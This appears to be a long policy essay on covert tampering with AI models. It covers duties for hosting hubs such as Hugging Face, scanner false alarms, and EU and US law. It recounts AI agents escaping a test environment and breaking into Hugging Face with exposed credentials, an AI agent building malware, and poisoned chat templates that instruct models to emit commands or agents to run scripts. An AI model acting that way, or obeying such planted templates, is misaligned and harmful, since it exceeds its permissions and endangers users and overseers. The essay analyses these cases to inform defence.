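Many providers already offer fixed version names, but a name that identifies only the model family is of little use. Cai and colleagues call for exact versions, including quantization details. The name should also cover the system prompt and chat template, so changing any of them produces a new name. The hospital could then record the name with each discharge letter and later find every letter that a faulty version drafted.

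The strongest argument against strict notice rules is that some changes are urgent. Reports that Grok 4 was searching for Musk's views appeared around July 11, 2025. By July 13, xAI had changed the prompt to forbid this but was still working on a fix to the model itself. A rule requiring 30 days' notice would have left the behavior in place for a month. Providers should be free to make safety fixes immediately and give notice within a day or so. They should still have to get the second approval, which takes minutes, because harmful edits can be made as quickly as fixes: the edit that caused the May incident was as quick to make as the one that fixed the July problem.

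Some providers would call every change an emergency if that let them avoid giving advance notice. Publishing the number of emergency changes would make this easier to spot.

Keeping old versions available can also conflict with safety fixes, because customers who stay on an old version are still exposed to its flaws. A provider could keep the old version available for six months by default but withdraw it early if it is dangerous. Running an old model ties up expensive processors, but storing its weights costs very little. Providers should therefore keep the weights after the service ends, so that an investigator can later compare the model's answers with those that customers saved.

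Commercial secrecy is a weaker objection to notices than to published prompts. A provider can announce that the weights changed on March 3 without explaining how, and disclosing the number of bits per weight reveals little about its methods. But a system prompt may contain months of work. A company that wants to keep its prompt private could put the prompt's hash in a transparency log and show the text to an outside assessor, who could confirm after an incident which prompt was in use. The public could not check that prompt for slanted instructions, so this is a poor substitute for publication when a chatbot answers political questions from millions of people.

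Outside monitoring can make a notice requirement harder to evade. If a monitor detects an unannounced change, the provider has to explain it, which the providers contacted in 2025 had no duty to do. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues put the cost of hourly checks at about $0.52 per endpoint per year, so monitoring a thousand endpoints would cost roughly $520 a year in fees to the providers. Most of the expense would be paying people to investigate the alarms.

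## Duties for model-hosting platforms

People who run a model on their own computers usually download its files from a hub that neither they nor the developer controls. Hugging Face had more than 18 million users and 3 million models in September 2026, when NVIDIA agreed to buy it for about $12.9 billion. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) reports that more than 200,000 companies also use it. A duty on a few large hubs could therefore protect more people than a duty on thousands of volunteers. It could also do more harm if it is badly designed, because an uploader whom Hugging Face excludes loses most of their audience.

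### What a hub controls

A model-hosting platform decides who can open an account and what it is called. On Hugging Face, a model's full name joins the account name and the model's own name, as in "openai/privacy-filter". According to Hugging Face's documentation, each model has a repository that keeps a history of changes, and organizations can choose which members may edit it. The platform also scans files, displays warnings, ranks popular models and removes repositories. Its servers handle every download, so it can record which account or internet address fetched which file. It has no control over copies on users' computers or on other sites.

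Each of these powers could become a duty, and each duty addresses a different failure.

| Duty | Failure it addresses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Removal on notice | A harmful file stays online after someone reports it | Copies survive elsewhere |
| Alerts to past downloaders | People keep running a file that the hub has removed | The alert comes after the harm |
| Retired names | A stranger takes over a deleted account's name | The stranger picks a similar name instead |
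| Verified publishers | A stranger poses as a known developer | Someone steals the real developer's account |
| Unalterable versions | An uploader swaps a file after people have checked it | The file was harmful from the start |
| Incident reports | Users do not learn that someone broke into the hub | Nobody notices the intrusion |
| Screening before publication | People download a file before anyone has examined it | The scanner does not recognize the attack |

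### Five malicious models among 3.27 million repositories

On November 26, 2026, the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, all in GGUF format. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports 2,428 downloads of these repositories by the next day. One person can download a model several times, and nobody knows how many computers the malware infected, so the downloads don't establish the number of victims given in the title.

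Two of the models came from an account called Mir2k and had 1,946 of the downloads, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026). Each file contained Windows spyware in a part that model software never reads. An altered chat template contained an instruction to begin every answer with a command that would start the spyware if the user ran it. In the other three models, from an account called timdedid, a common phrase triggered instructions in the template for AI agents to download and run a script.

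The hidden program alone would be ordinary malware. But the altered templates changed what the models wrote, so all five models were covert modifications.

The scan could not have found a backdoor in the weights, because Malspark's tool looks for suspicious templates and hidden data. The tool can rebuild a clean file, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so a backdoor there would survive. The scan also counted only models that were online that day. It found five models with two particular kinds of tampering, and the total number of tampered models on the hub could be much higher.

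### What the hub's scanners missed

Hugging Face already scans for malware whenever someone changes a repository, using scanners from Cisco and the security companies Protect AI and JFrog. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* describes a scan of every file. However, KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), a German report on the Malspark findings, cites documentation that limits the virus scan to files under 2 GB. A 4-bit copy of a model with 9 billion weights takes up about 5 GB, so such a limit would exclude most GGUF files that people use as chatbots.

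The scanners have also missed small files. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a fake model that gave an attacker remote control of any computer that loaded it. It stayed online for three days in March and had 108 downloads. When researchers found it, each of the hub's scanners had either reported "No issue" or not yet finished.

A larger campaign began in September. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reports that Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories from seven accounts, with a combined total of over 32,000 downloads. The repositories posed as small Qwen2 test models and used victims' servers to mine cryptocurrency. Protect AI's and JFrog's scanners looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and did not detect what the attackers' Python code would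 do.

On November 24, an AI agent published a fake Llama model that stole passwords and keys. It first ran the model on its own machine and exposed its operator's credentials. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published another malicious model, which drew no warning. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day and that JFrog found no outside victims.

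A simple check for weights might have caught several of these fakes. The March model, the most popular model in the autumn campaign and the AI agent's later model contained no real weights. A hub could automatically hold any repository that is presented as a language model and contains code but no weights. Some legitimate repositories, such as unfinished uploads, would also fit that description, so a person should review each held repository before the hub removes it.

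Apart from the altered templates, these cases attacked users' computers rather than changing how a model behaves. They show how easily a malicious upload can reach users, but not how often people tamper with weights. The hub's scanners do not test for weight tampering.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

False alarms are as much a problem for malware scanners as for scanners that look for backdoored weights. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, puts the number of GGUF repositories at 226,310. If a scanner caught all five malicious repositories but wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others, it would produce about 226 false alarms.

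| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,263 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 226 | 2% |
| 0.01% | 23 | 18% |
| 0.001% | 2 | about 70% |

These figures rule out automatic removal but not scanning. An analyst who spent half an hour on each of the 226 false alarms would finish in about three weeks. Most of this work would be needed only once. Fogel and colleagues counted about 180,000 GGUF repositories in April, which suggests that users add roughly 200 a day. At a rate of 0.1%, new repositories would cause one false alarm every five days. Updates to existing models would add more, as would any rescan of old files after the scanner is improved.

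If the hub scanned every kind of model, the same error rate across all 3,273,389 repositories would produce about 3,273 false alarms, or 41 weeks of work for one analyst.

Wrong flags burden uploaders. In the forum thread *Problems with automatic virus scanning using ClamAV*, a user whose data file had triggered a warning asked what was wrong with it and how to get it scanned again. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, code inside model files is not always malicious, and JFrog's scanner is an attempt to reduce false positives. A hub with a duty to scan should also have to explain each flag and offer a new scan within a day or so.

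When a platform flags a file, it should normally issue a warning and have a person review the file. Blocking the file immediately makes sense when its hash matches that of a file a person has already confirmed as malicious, since a mistake is then very unlikely.

### Removal on notice

The mildest duty requires a hub to act only when someone reports a problem. Hugging Face seems to do this fairly quickly. By November 29, two days after Malspark published its report, the hub had disabled all five models.

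Copies of a model often stay online after a platform removes it. KIberblick found one of timdedid's models still available from Ollama on the same day, with 173 downloads. Its SHA-256 hash matched that of the malicious file on Hugging Face. In the autumn campaign, Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope removed the attackers' accounts, but 19 new repositories appeared within days. Antipov reports that a copy of the most popular fake was still online after Hugging Face blocked the original.

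Hubs should publish the hashes of the files they remove, with the date and the reason, so that other hosts can search for the same files. Small hosts can compare their files with the list instead of running their own scanners. A mirror that automatically copies models from Hugging Face could apply Hugging Face's removals the same way.

An attacker can evade a list of hashes of malicious model files by changing one byte of a file. Listing a separate hash for the malicious template would make evasion slightly harder, because that hash would match the same template in another model. It would not match a rewritten template, so hosts cannot rely on the list alone.

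Hugging Face advises the owner of a flagged repository to delete the suspicious file, after which the repository appears as safe again. This is reasonable if the owner made an honest mistake, but if the owner is the attacker, it removes the only sign that earlier visitors downloaded something dangerous. The warning should stay on the page after the file is deleted.

Removal duties also invite false reports, for example from a competitor. The hub could suspend downloads for a few hours while it examines the evidence, and restore them if the report was wrong. An anonymous uploader can appeal through their account without giving a legal name. A university or volunteer host mainly needs a published contact address and someone who reads the messages.

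A duty to remove covertly modified models should not extend to every model that somebody considers dangerous. In July, Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models openly tagged as having had their safeguards removed. In October, Hugging Face took down one that its creator advertised for cyberattacks, but it left others with similar descriptions online and did not explain why it treated them differently.

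All five malicious models that Malspark found advertised themselves as "uncensored". Even if all five were among those 6,500, they would make up fewer than one in a thousand. Treating the label as evidence of tampering would therefore mostly affect people who had honestly described their changes. The hub may have other reasons to ban such models, but to detect covert modification it should check whether the files do something that the description hides.

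### Alerts to people who already have the file

Removing a model does not protect people who have already downloaded it, so they also need an alert. Mir2k, for example, uploaded the two models with harmless templates on November 22 and 24, then replaced the templates on November 26. People who downloaded the models before the change have the hidden program but not the instruction that starts it, so they would notice nothing strange in the models' answers.

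In 2024 an intruder may have obtained secrets that Hugging Face users had stored with their apps. The company revoked the affected access tokens and emailed their owners, according to Dataconomy's *huggingface was hacked* (2024). Emailing everyone who downloaded a malicious model would be harder, because people can download public models without logging in.

It would also require the hub to keep a list of who downloaded what. A court could demand the list or an intruder could steal it, which could expose a researcher who studies extremist chatbots or a dissident who uses a model their government has banned. Deleting the list after a few days would defeat its purpose because, although an attack like Mir2k's can develop within a week, the autumn campaign lasted about two months.

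A better solution would be for software that runs models to download the whole published list of removed files and compare it with the files on the computer. The list would be small enough to download every day. The hub would not learn which models anyone had, and the check would also work for people who got the file from a mirror. Hubs could still offer email alerts to users who ask for them.

Whoever maintains the list would have considerable power, since one wrong entry could stop a model from running on thousands of computers. The software should therefore show why a model was flagged and let the user decide whether to run it, except perhaps in organizations that choose stricter settings.

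### Abandoned account names

Many programs fetch a model by name each time they need it. If the model's publisher deletes their account, someone else can register the account name and publish a different model under it. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls this model namespace reuse.

If a developer deletes its Hugging Face account, programs that use its models stop working, which alerts their users. If the developer first transfers the models to another account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, and the programs keep working. But if the developer then deletes the old account and a stranger registers its name, the redirect ends and the programs receive the stranger's files without interruption.

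Google and Microsoft both offered models in their cloud catalogs whose original accounts no longer existed. Unit 42 registered one abandoned name from each catalog and uploaded its own model under each. When the researchers deployed these models through the two services, they gained access to the machines running them. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could claim. After Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, Google began searching its catalog daily for models whose owners had disappeared.

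The simplest remedy is for a hub never to give a deleted account's name to anyone else. This costs almost nothing, even for a small host, and requires no information about the uploader. The original owner could get the name back with a recovery code. A few people would miss out on a short or attractive name, but that seems a minor drawback.

Renamed accounts need a slightly different rule. The AI agent's account changed its name between its two malicious models, so a user who looked up the account would have seen no connection between them. Showing the old name would reveal the connection, but people also change names for private reasons, such as to escape harassment. The hub could instead show when the name last changed and carry over any earlier warnings.

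### Impersonation and verified publishers

An attacker can also choose a name that resembles a legitimate one. In late April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that removes personal information from text. An attacker then published a repository called "Open-OSS/privacy-filter", copying OpenAI's description almost word for word and adding instructions to run a script that stole passwords and other data. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the repository reached the top of Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in 18 hours.

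The attackers probably inflated these numbers to make the model look trustworthy. If so, the hub's ranking helped them. Hugging Face disabled the repository. Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer found six more repositories with similar malicious code and names that referred to models such as Qwen and DeepSeek.

A hub could verify publishers by asking them to place a code on their official website. OpenAI's page would then show that its account belongs to the owner of openai.com, and the fake OpenAI page would not. This check is easy to run because it needs no passports or company documents. It would not have helped users who never looked at the verification label, so the hub should also keep new, unverified accounts out of the trending list for the first few days.

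Verification disadvantages anonymous researchers if users start to distrust unverified accounts. A volunteer with no website, for example, may have published reliable conversions for years. The hub can reduce this problem by also showing an account's age and earlier releases. It should not exclude unverified accounts from ordinary search results or require a legal identity.

Mir2k abused the freedom to use well-known names by creating twelve empty repositories named after models that people expected, such as "Qwen4-27B". A line under the name stating that the repository does not belong to Alibaba would warn users. Banning well-known names from other people's uploads would be too strict, because it would force volunteers to disguise their models' origins. More than 100,000 derived copies of Qwen models exist, and their names usually need to show what they derive from.

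Like a badge for signed models, the label should name what the hub has checked, for example "Controls openai.com". Verification also gives the hub's owner some power over its competitors. NVIDIA itself publishes models on Hugging Face. Huang promises that the hub will support every model builder, and an independent appeal would make that promise easier to trust.

### Versions that nobody can change

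A hospital can test a model on Monday and download an altered one on Friday if its software always fetches the latest version. Hugging Face keeps a history of changes, which offers some protection because users can specify the exact version they want. Unit 42 recommends doing so and keeping a private copy of any important model.

A user of Mir2k's models who had specified the version from November 24 would not have received the altered template but would still have received the hidden program. Fixing the version preserves whatever was in the file, so it works best for a model that somebody has already examined.

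Few users will specify a version unless their software does it for them. A hub could include the current version in its download instructions by default, and show a notice when a later version changes the template, the code or the weights. A notice that the chat template had changed that day would have been a useful warning on November 26, though users could not have told from it whether the change was a repair or an attack.

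For a version to be unalterable, the hub must also prevent owners from quietly rewriting its history. The GGUF repositories hold 2.56 petabytes, an average of about 11 gigabytes each, but Hugging Face can keep old versions without storing every file in full again, because its storage system splits files into pieces and keeps only one copy of each distinct piece. A new template therefore adds little, while a complete retraining adds almost the whole file again. A small host without such a system could keep only the hashes and dates of old versions.

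Hubs must still be able to delete a file, such as one containing private medical data. They can leave the hash, the date and the reason in the history, so users know that a version existed and why they can no longer get it. This duty has little effect on anonymous uploaders if the permanent record contains their account name and not their email address.

### When someone breaks into the hub

All these duties depend on the hub itself being secure. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when AI agents escaped from the test environment and searched other companies' systems for answers. No human had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents found 14 Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed on the internet, all with permission to change files.

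The agents then uploaded a malicious dataset. When Hugging Face's systems processed it, the agents ran their own code on those systems, and they obtained further credentials over a weekend. The company cut off their access on July 13 and disclosed the intrusion three days later. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company found no evidence of tampering with public models.

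That finding is reassuring, but it depends on the records that Hugging Face still had and examined. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that the agents obtained write access to some systems and reached a store of 136 keys. Changes made with the stolen user credentials would also look like the owners' own work. Outsiders cannot use the hub's hashes to settle whether files were changed, because the intruder may have changed the hashes too.

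Users need evidence of a model's integrity that the hosting hub does not control. If IBM signs a model and records the signature in an outside transparency log, a hospital can check its copy even after an intrusion at the hub. Investigators can also compare the hub's current file with an older copy on an independent mirror. Although mirrors make it harder to remove a model from circulation, they help reveal secret changes. A rule so expensive that it forced mirrors to close would leave users with fewer places to get models and less evidence of tampering.

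A duty to report incidents should require a first notice within a few days, a fuller account later, and a date on each correction. Hugging Face published a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27 and later corrected its account of how long the attack had lasted and what the affected datasets contained. Such errors are normal in an early report, and a law that punished them would encourage companies to wait.

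For detecting covert modification, the most useful breach report would list the repositories the intruder could have changed, the period when the intruder had access, and the file hashes from before and after that period. A volunteer host may not have the logs to produce this, but it could at least warn its users promptly and tell them to compare their files with another source.

### Screening before publication

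The strictest duty would require a hub to block downloads of a file until it had scanned it. This would have helped with the March model, which people downloaded before some scanners had finished. A scan normally takes a few minutes, so most uploaders would barely notice the delay, as long as the hub kept the queue from growing to several days.

Screening every model thoroughly would be slow. Reading the 2.56 petabytes of GGUF files at one gigabyte per second would take about a month, and testing the weights for backdoors would take more time.

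It makes more sense to screen code first. Fewer than 2% of the repositories that Siddiq and colleagues examined contain custom code. Reviewing each of these for ten minutes would take one person about three years, so a large hub can assign several people to do it as a one-time project. AI models could do much of the review. Hugging Face used one to analyze more than 17,000 records of the July intrusion within hours. Uploads without custom code could appear after the ordinary scan.

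Stricter file formats can remove some hiding places without anyone having to judge what is malicious. Mir2k hid its program after the end of the weights. Düzgün notes that this does not work in Safetensors, another common format, because its loader rejects files with unexplained extra data. A hub could apply the same test to GGUF by comparing a file's length with the length its header implies. Even a small host could run this test, because it needs only the beginning of the file. Before adopting it, a hub would have to check how many harmless files fail.

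Screening also creates a new risk for the hub, because examining more files gives attackers more chances to exploit its tools. The July intrusion began in a system that automatically opened an uploaded dataset. The machines that screen files should have no access to the stored models or to other credentials. A small host that cannot isolate them safely would be better off relying on a larger hub's results.

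Researchers need an exception because they publish backdoored models for others to study. Haselhorst and colleagues used several such models to test their detection method. A hub could permit these models with a prominent warning and a click to confirm. It could do so without requiring a university affiliation, since independent researchers do this work too.

Governments could reasonably expect every host, however small, to act on reports, prevent old names from being reused, and publish the hashes of removed files. They should require human review of code and formal incident reports only from hosts above a certain size. Testing weights is not yet reliable or cheap enough to be a condition of publication.

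## What existing laws and procurement rules require

Legislators wrote most of the relevant laws to deal with dangerous products, illegal content or computer crime, not covert modification. Applying them all to one case is the easiest way to see how much they cover.

Suppose an uploader fine-tunes a popular Qwen model from Alibaba, with 7 billion weights, to favor job applicants from a particular staffing agency. The uploader then publishes it on Hugging Face as an ordinary copy, under the original's open-source license. A European software company builds a recruitment tool on this copy and sells it to a hospital, which uses it to sort applications from nurses. As of December 2026, the law requires the uploader, Alibaba, Hugging Face, the software company and the hospital to do very little to prevent, record or report the change.

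### General-purpose models under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Under European Commission guidelines (2025), a language model normally counts as general-purpose if training it took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. Providers must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

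The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) includes a documentation form that asks for evidence of a model's authenticity, such as a hash, and for the names of any models it derives from. This information could help expose a false copy. For example, a company with the hash of Alibaba's model could tell that a file someone else uploaded was not Alibaba's, but not why it differed.

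Hugging Face does not become a model's provider by hosting it. The guidelines include the case of a developer that uploads its model to another party's repository, and they treat the developer as the provider. In the example, the AI Act's model rules therefore apply mainly to Alibaba, unless the uploader also counts as a provider.

### The one-third threshold

Someone who modifies another developer's model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training computation as an indication of such a change.

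Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token. Fine-tuning 7 billion weights on 10 million tokens therefore takes 6 × 7 billion × 10 million, or 4.2 × 10^17 operations. If Alibaba trained the original model on 15 trillion tokens, it used about 6.3 × 10^23 operations, and the threshold is a third of that, or 2.1 × 10^23. This is 500,000 times the compute the uploader used for fine-tuning. To reach the threshold, the uploader would have to train the model on 5 trillion tokens.

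Modifiers who do not know the original figure and cannot estimate it instead use a third of 10^23 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^22, for an ordinary general-purpose model.

| Change to a model with 7 billion weights | Training operations | Compared with the substitute threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens | 4.2 × 10^17 | 79,000 times below |
| Fine-tuning on 1 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10^19 | 790 times below |
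| Fine-tuning on 794 billion tokens | 3.3 × 10^22 | At the threshold |
| Editing the chat template or a few weights by hand | 0 | Can never reach it |

The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on the same data takes more computation for a large model than for a small one, so a fixed number would treat people who modify small models more leniently. It also acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion and that it may change its approach. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes an earlier draft that set the limit at a third of 10^22 operations. The uploader would also have been below that limit, by a factor of about 8,000.

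The amount of computation used to modify a model is a reasonable guide to how much its general abilities have changed, but it gives almost no indication of hidden behavior. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor. A compute threshold low enough to cover the uploader would also cover many volunteers who openly fine-tune models for ordinary purposes, and it would still miss an altered chat template.

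The European Commission notes that its guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. A regulator could therefore argue that someone who made a small change to a model became a provider because the change greatly increased the model's systemic risk. That argument might work for a backdoor in one of the most powerful models. It would be weak for a change that makes a model favor one agency's nurses, because the change adds no new capabilities and the harm is limited.

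The uploader may also fall outside the rules because putting a model on the market means supplying it, even for free, in the course of a commercial activity. A hobbyist might not meet that condition. An uploader secretly paid by the staffing agency probably would, but a regulator could not see the payment on the model's page.

A modifier who crossed the threshold would have to document the changes and the new training data, though not the whole model. That documentation would be close to the record an investigator would want, but the law requires it only for modifications so large that hardly anyone attempts them.

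The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that the final guidelines apply the threshold only to parties other than the model's original developer. The developer's own later changes, whatever their size, are part of the same model, and the developer must keep its documentation up to date. If Alibaba silently repaired a chat template, it might therefore have to record the repair as a relevant change, unless it qualified for the open-source exemption.

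### The open-source exemption and systemic risk

Providers of free and open-source models do not have to keep the technical documentation or supply it to companies that build on the model, and those outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there. All open-source providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

To qualify, the provider must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use. The license must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. A license does not qualify if it bans commercial use or requires companies with many users to get separate permission. Terms that restrict dangerous uses can be acceptable. The provider also cannot charge for the model, and the Commission treats some indirect arrangements as charging, such as hosting the model only on a website with paid advertisements.

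The act justifies the exemption partly by the transparency of open models. That makes sense for a model's architecture, which anyone can inspect, but it is a weaker reason to exempt documentation of the training process, because published weights do not show how someone produced or altered them. The exemption removes a possible source of evidence about the models that third parties can most easily change. It also spares volunteers paperwork that many could not manage, and a dishonest uploader would probably falsify the documents anyway.

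The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can add other models. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure from attack. The Qwen model in the example took 6.3 × 10^23 operations to train, about one-sixteenth of the threshold.

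Even for a larger model, these duties mainly protect the developer's own copy. If an intruder altered the weights on a developer's servers before release, the developer might have breached its cybersecurity duty. Under the Code of Practice, the commitment to protect a model's weights ends when the developer makes them available for download. After that, the commitment does not require the developer to protect copies on other people's accounts.

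Incident reporting also depends on harm. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A hidden bias against an ethnic group could meet that definition once it affected applicants. Merely finding a tampered copy would not be enough, and a hidden bias toward one staffing agency probably would not be either.

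### Cybersecurity for high-risk systems

The AI Act treats software that sorts job applicants as high-risk, so the recruitment tool falls under Article 15, the act's most relevant rule for this case. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have suitable protection against attempts to poison training data or tamper with pretrained components. The software company would therefore have to consider the possibility that someone had altered the model it downloaded. Article 15 does not prescribe a method, so the company could choose among signatures, re-derivation, testing and other measures.

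The hospital would also have to follow the instructions for using the tool, monitor how it worked and retain the logs the hospital controls. These duties could help the hospital notice that applicants from one agency were doing unusually well, but they would not require it to inspect the model.

None of this applies yet, because in July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules by adopting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the regulation did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models.

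| EU duty | Who has it in the example | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act duties for general-purpose models released since August 2, 2025 | Alibaba, subject to the open-source exemption | In force, with fines possible since August 2, 2026 |
| The same duties for older models | Alibaba | Compliance due by August 2, 2027 |
| AI Act cybersecurity duties for recruitment tools | The software company | Start on December 2, 2027 |
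| Incident reports under the Cyber Resilience Act | The software company | In force since September 11, 2026 |
| Main security duties under the Cyber Resilience Act | The software company | Start on December 11, 2027 |
| Digital Services Act | Hugging Face | In force since February 17, 2024 |

High-risk AI in products that already need safety approval has until August 2, 2028.

According to EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which reproduces the amended text, a high-risk system already on the market when the new rules start has to comply only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2, 2030. If the company started selling its recruitment tool to private hospitals in 2026 and never redesigned it, Article 15 might never apply to the tool. It is unclear whether silently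 replacing the model would count as a significant design change.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices that companies supply commercially, which would normally include the recruitment tool. The Act's reporting rules already apply. If the tool's maker learned that attackers were exploiting a vulnerability in the tool, or that a severe security incident had affected it, the company would have to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. It would also have to inform affected users.

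An incident can count as severe if it harms the product's ability to protect the integrity of important data or functions. A secretly altered model could qualify, since ranking applicants is the tool's main function. But the act was designed around conventional software flaws, and it is uncertain whether it covers a hidden preference in a model's weights. The reporting duty also starts only when the company learns of the problem.

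From December 2027, the company will have to check that outside components, including free ones, do not compromise the product's security. It will also have to list at least the product's main software components and protect programs and settings against unauthorized changes. Together these duties come close to requiring a check on where a model came from, but they do not expressly require the company to compare the model with the original or to obtain an AI bill of materials.

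The Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act treat people who modify products differently. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, someone who makes a substantial modification and supplies the result commercially takes on the manufacturer's duties. A change is substantial if it affects the product's compliance with the security requirements or alters its intended purpose, so even a one-line edit can count.

The act may still not cover the person who uploads a model. It defines software as computer code, and lawyers could disagree about whether a file of weights alone qualifies. A volunteer who gives away a model outside any commercial activity is not a manufacturer. The act's introduction also states that merely hosting a product on an open repository does not count as supplying it, which protects hubs and mirrors.

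### Host liability under the Digital Services Act

Hugging Face's clearest EU duties come from the Digital Services Act, which covers services that store content for their users. A host is not liable for illegal content it does not know about. Once it knows, it can lose this protection unless it quickly removes the content or blocks access to it. The act also forbids EU countries from requiring hosts to monitor everything they store.

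A hub must let anyone, including people without an account, report content they believe is illegal. A precise enough report can give the hub the knowledge that ends its protection from liability, provided a careful host could recognize the illegality without a detailed legal examination. If the hub removes a model, it must usually give the uploader its reasons. Larger platforms must also offer a way to complain about the decision.

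The result of a report depends on whether the model is illegal, and covert modification is not illegal in itself. Malspark found five GGUF models that contained or fetched malicious programs, a problem a host could easily recognize. A report that a model favors one agency's nurses is much harder to judge. The uploader may have broken consumer law by describing the model falsely for commercial reasons, or trademark law by misusing Alibaba's name, but Hugging Face would probably need to investigate to find out.

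The hub can still remove the model under its own terms, as usually happens with suspicious uploads. But the Digital Services Act does not require the hub to scan weights, verify a declared parent or warn people who have already downloaded a file. The act's strictest duties, including regular assessments of the risks a platform creates, apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Hugging Face has far fewer registered users worldwide, although the act's count can include visitors without accounts.

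### Executive Order 14409

The United States has no federal law that resembles the AI Act. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary arrangement with AI developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model meets a classified threshold for advanced cyber capabilities. If the model does, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

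The order expressly rules out using this arrangement to create a mandatory license or approval for new models. It also selects models by their cyberattack and cyber defense capabilities, so a 7-billion-parameter model with a hidden hiring bias would be unlikely to be selected. Even if Alibaba had taken part, the government would have examined the original model before release, not the copy someone altered later.

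The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to participate, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. For covert modification, the bigger gap is that the order requires no record after the review. A participating developer would not have to publish a hash of the model the government examined, so customers could not use the review to check whether they had downloaded the same model.

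### State laws on frontier developers

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, explicitly mentions unauthorized modification of a model's weights. It has been in force since January 2026 and covers developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, counting their own later fine-tuning. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Unauthorized modification counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury.

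A developer that discovered a backdoor before anyone was hurt would therefore not have to report it under that part of the definition. Other parts cover harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that causes injury, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that increases catastrophic risk. A covert modification would be covered by these parts only if it led to one of those events.

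SB 53 also requires the largest developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized modification or transfer, including by insiders. This is one of the few existing duties that directly concern the integrity of weights, but it doesn't cover the open-weight copies in the example because they have already been released. The law's compute threshold is also more than 200 million times the uploader's 4.2 × 10^17 operations.

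New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The version the legislature passed in 2025 defined these incidents more broadly, and included a critical failure of controls on who could modify a frontier model if the failure showed an increased risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's, under which a modification counts only if it has already hurt someone.

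Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors could examine how a developer controls changes to its own weights. Like the other two laws, the Illinois law applies to large developers, not to a stranger who fine-tunes a small model, so none of the three would require anyone to record or report the change to the Qwen copy.

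### Security rules for defense contractors

US procurement law deals with tampering much more explicitly. The defense authorization act for 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, has two sections on the security of AI that the Department of Defense uses. Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025) highlights both because they cover tampering and, in one case, insider threats.

Section 1512 of the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act gave the Department of Defense 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to develop and implement a policy on AI security. The policy must address model tampering and supply-chain attacks, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, 2025). It must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring AI systems to protect them from "corruption and unauthorized manipulation". The section binds the department and not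 the companies that supply it.

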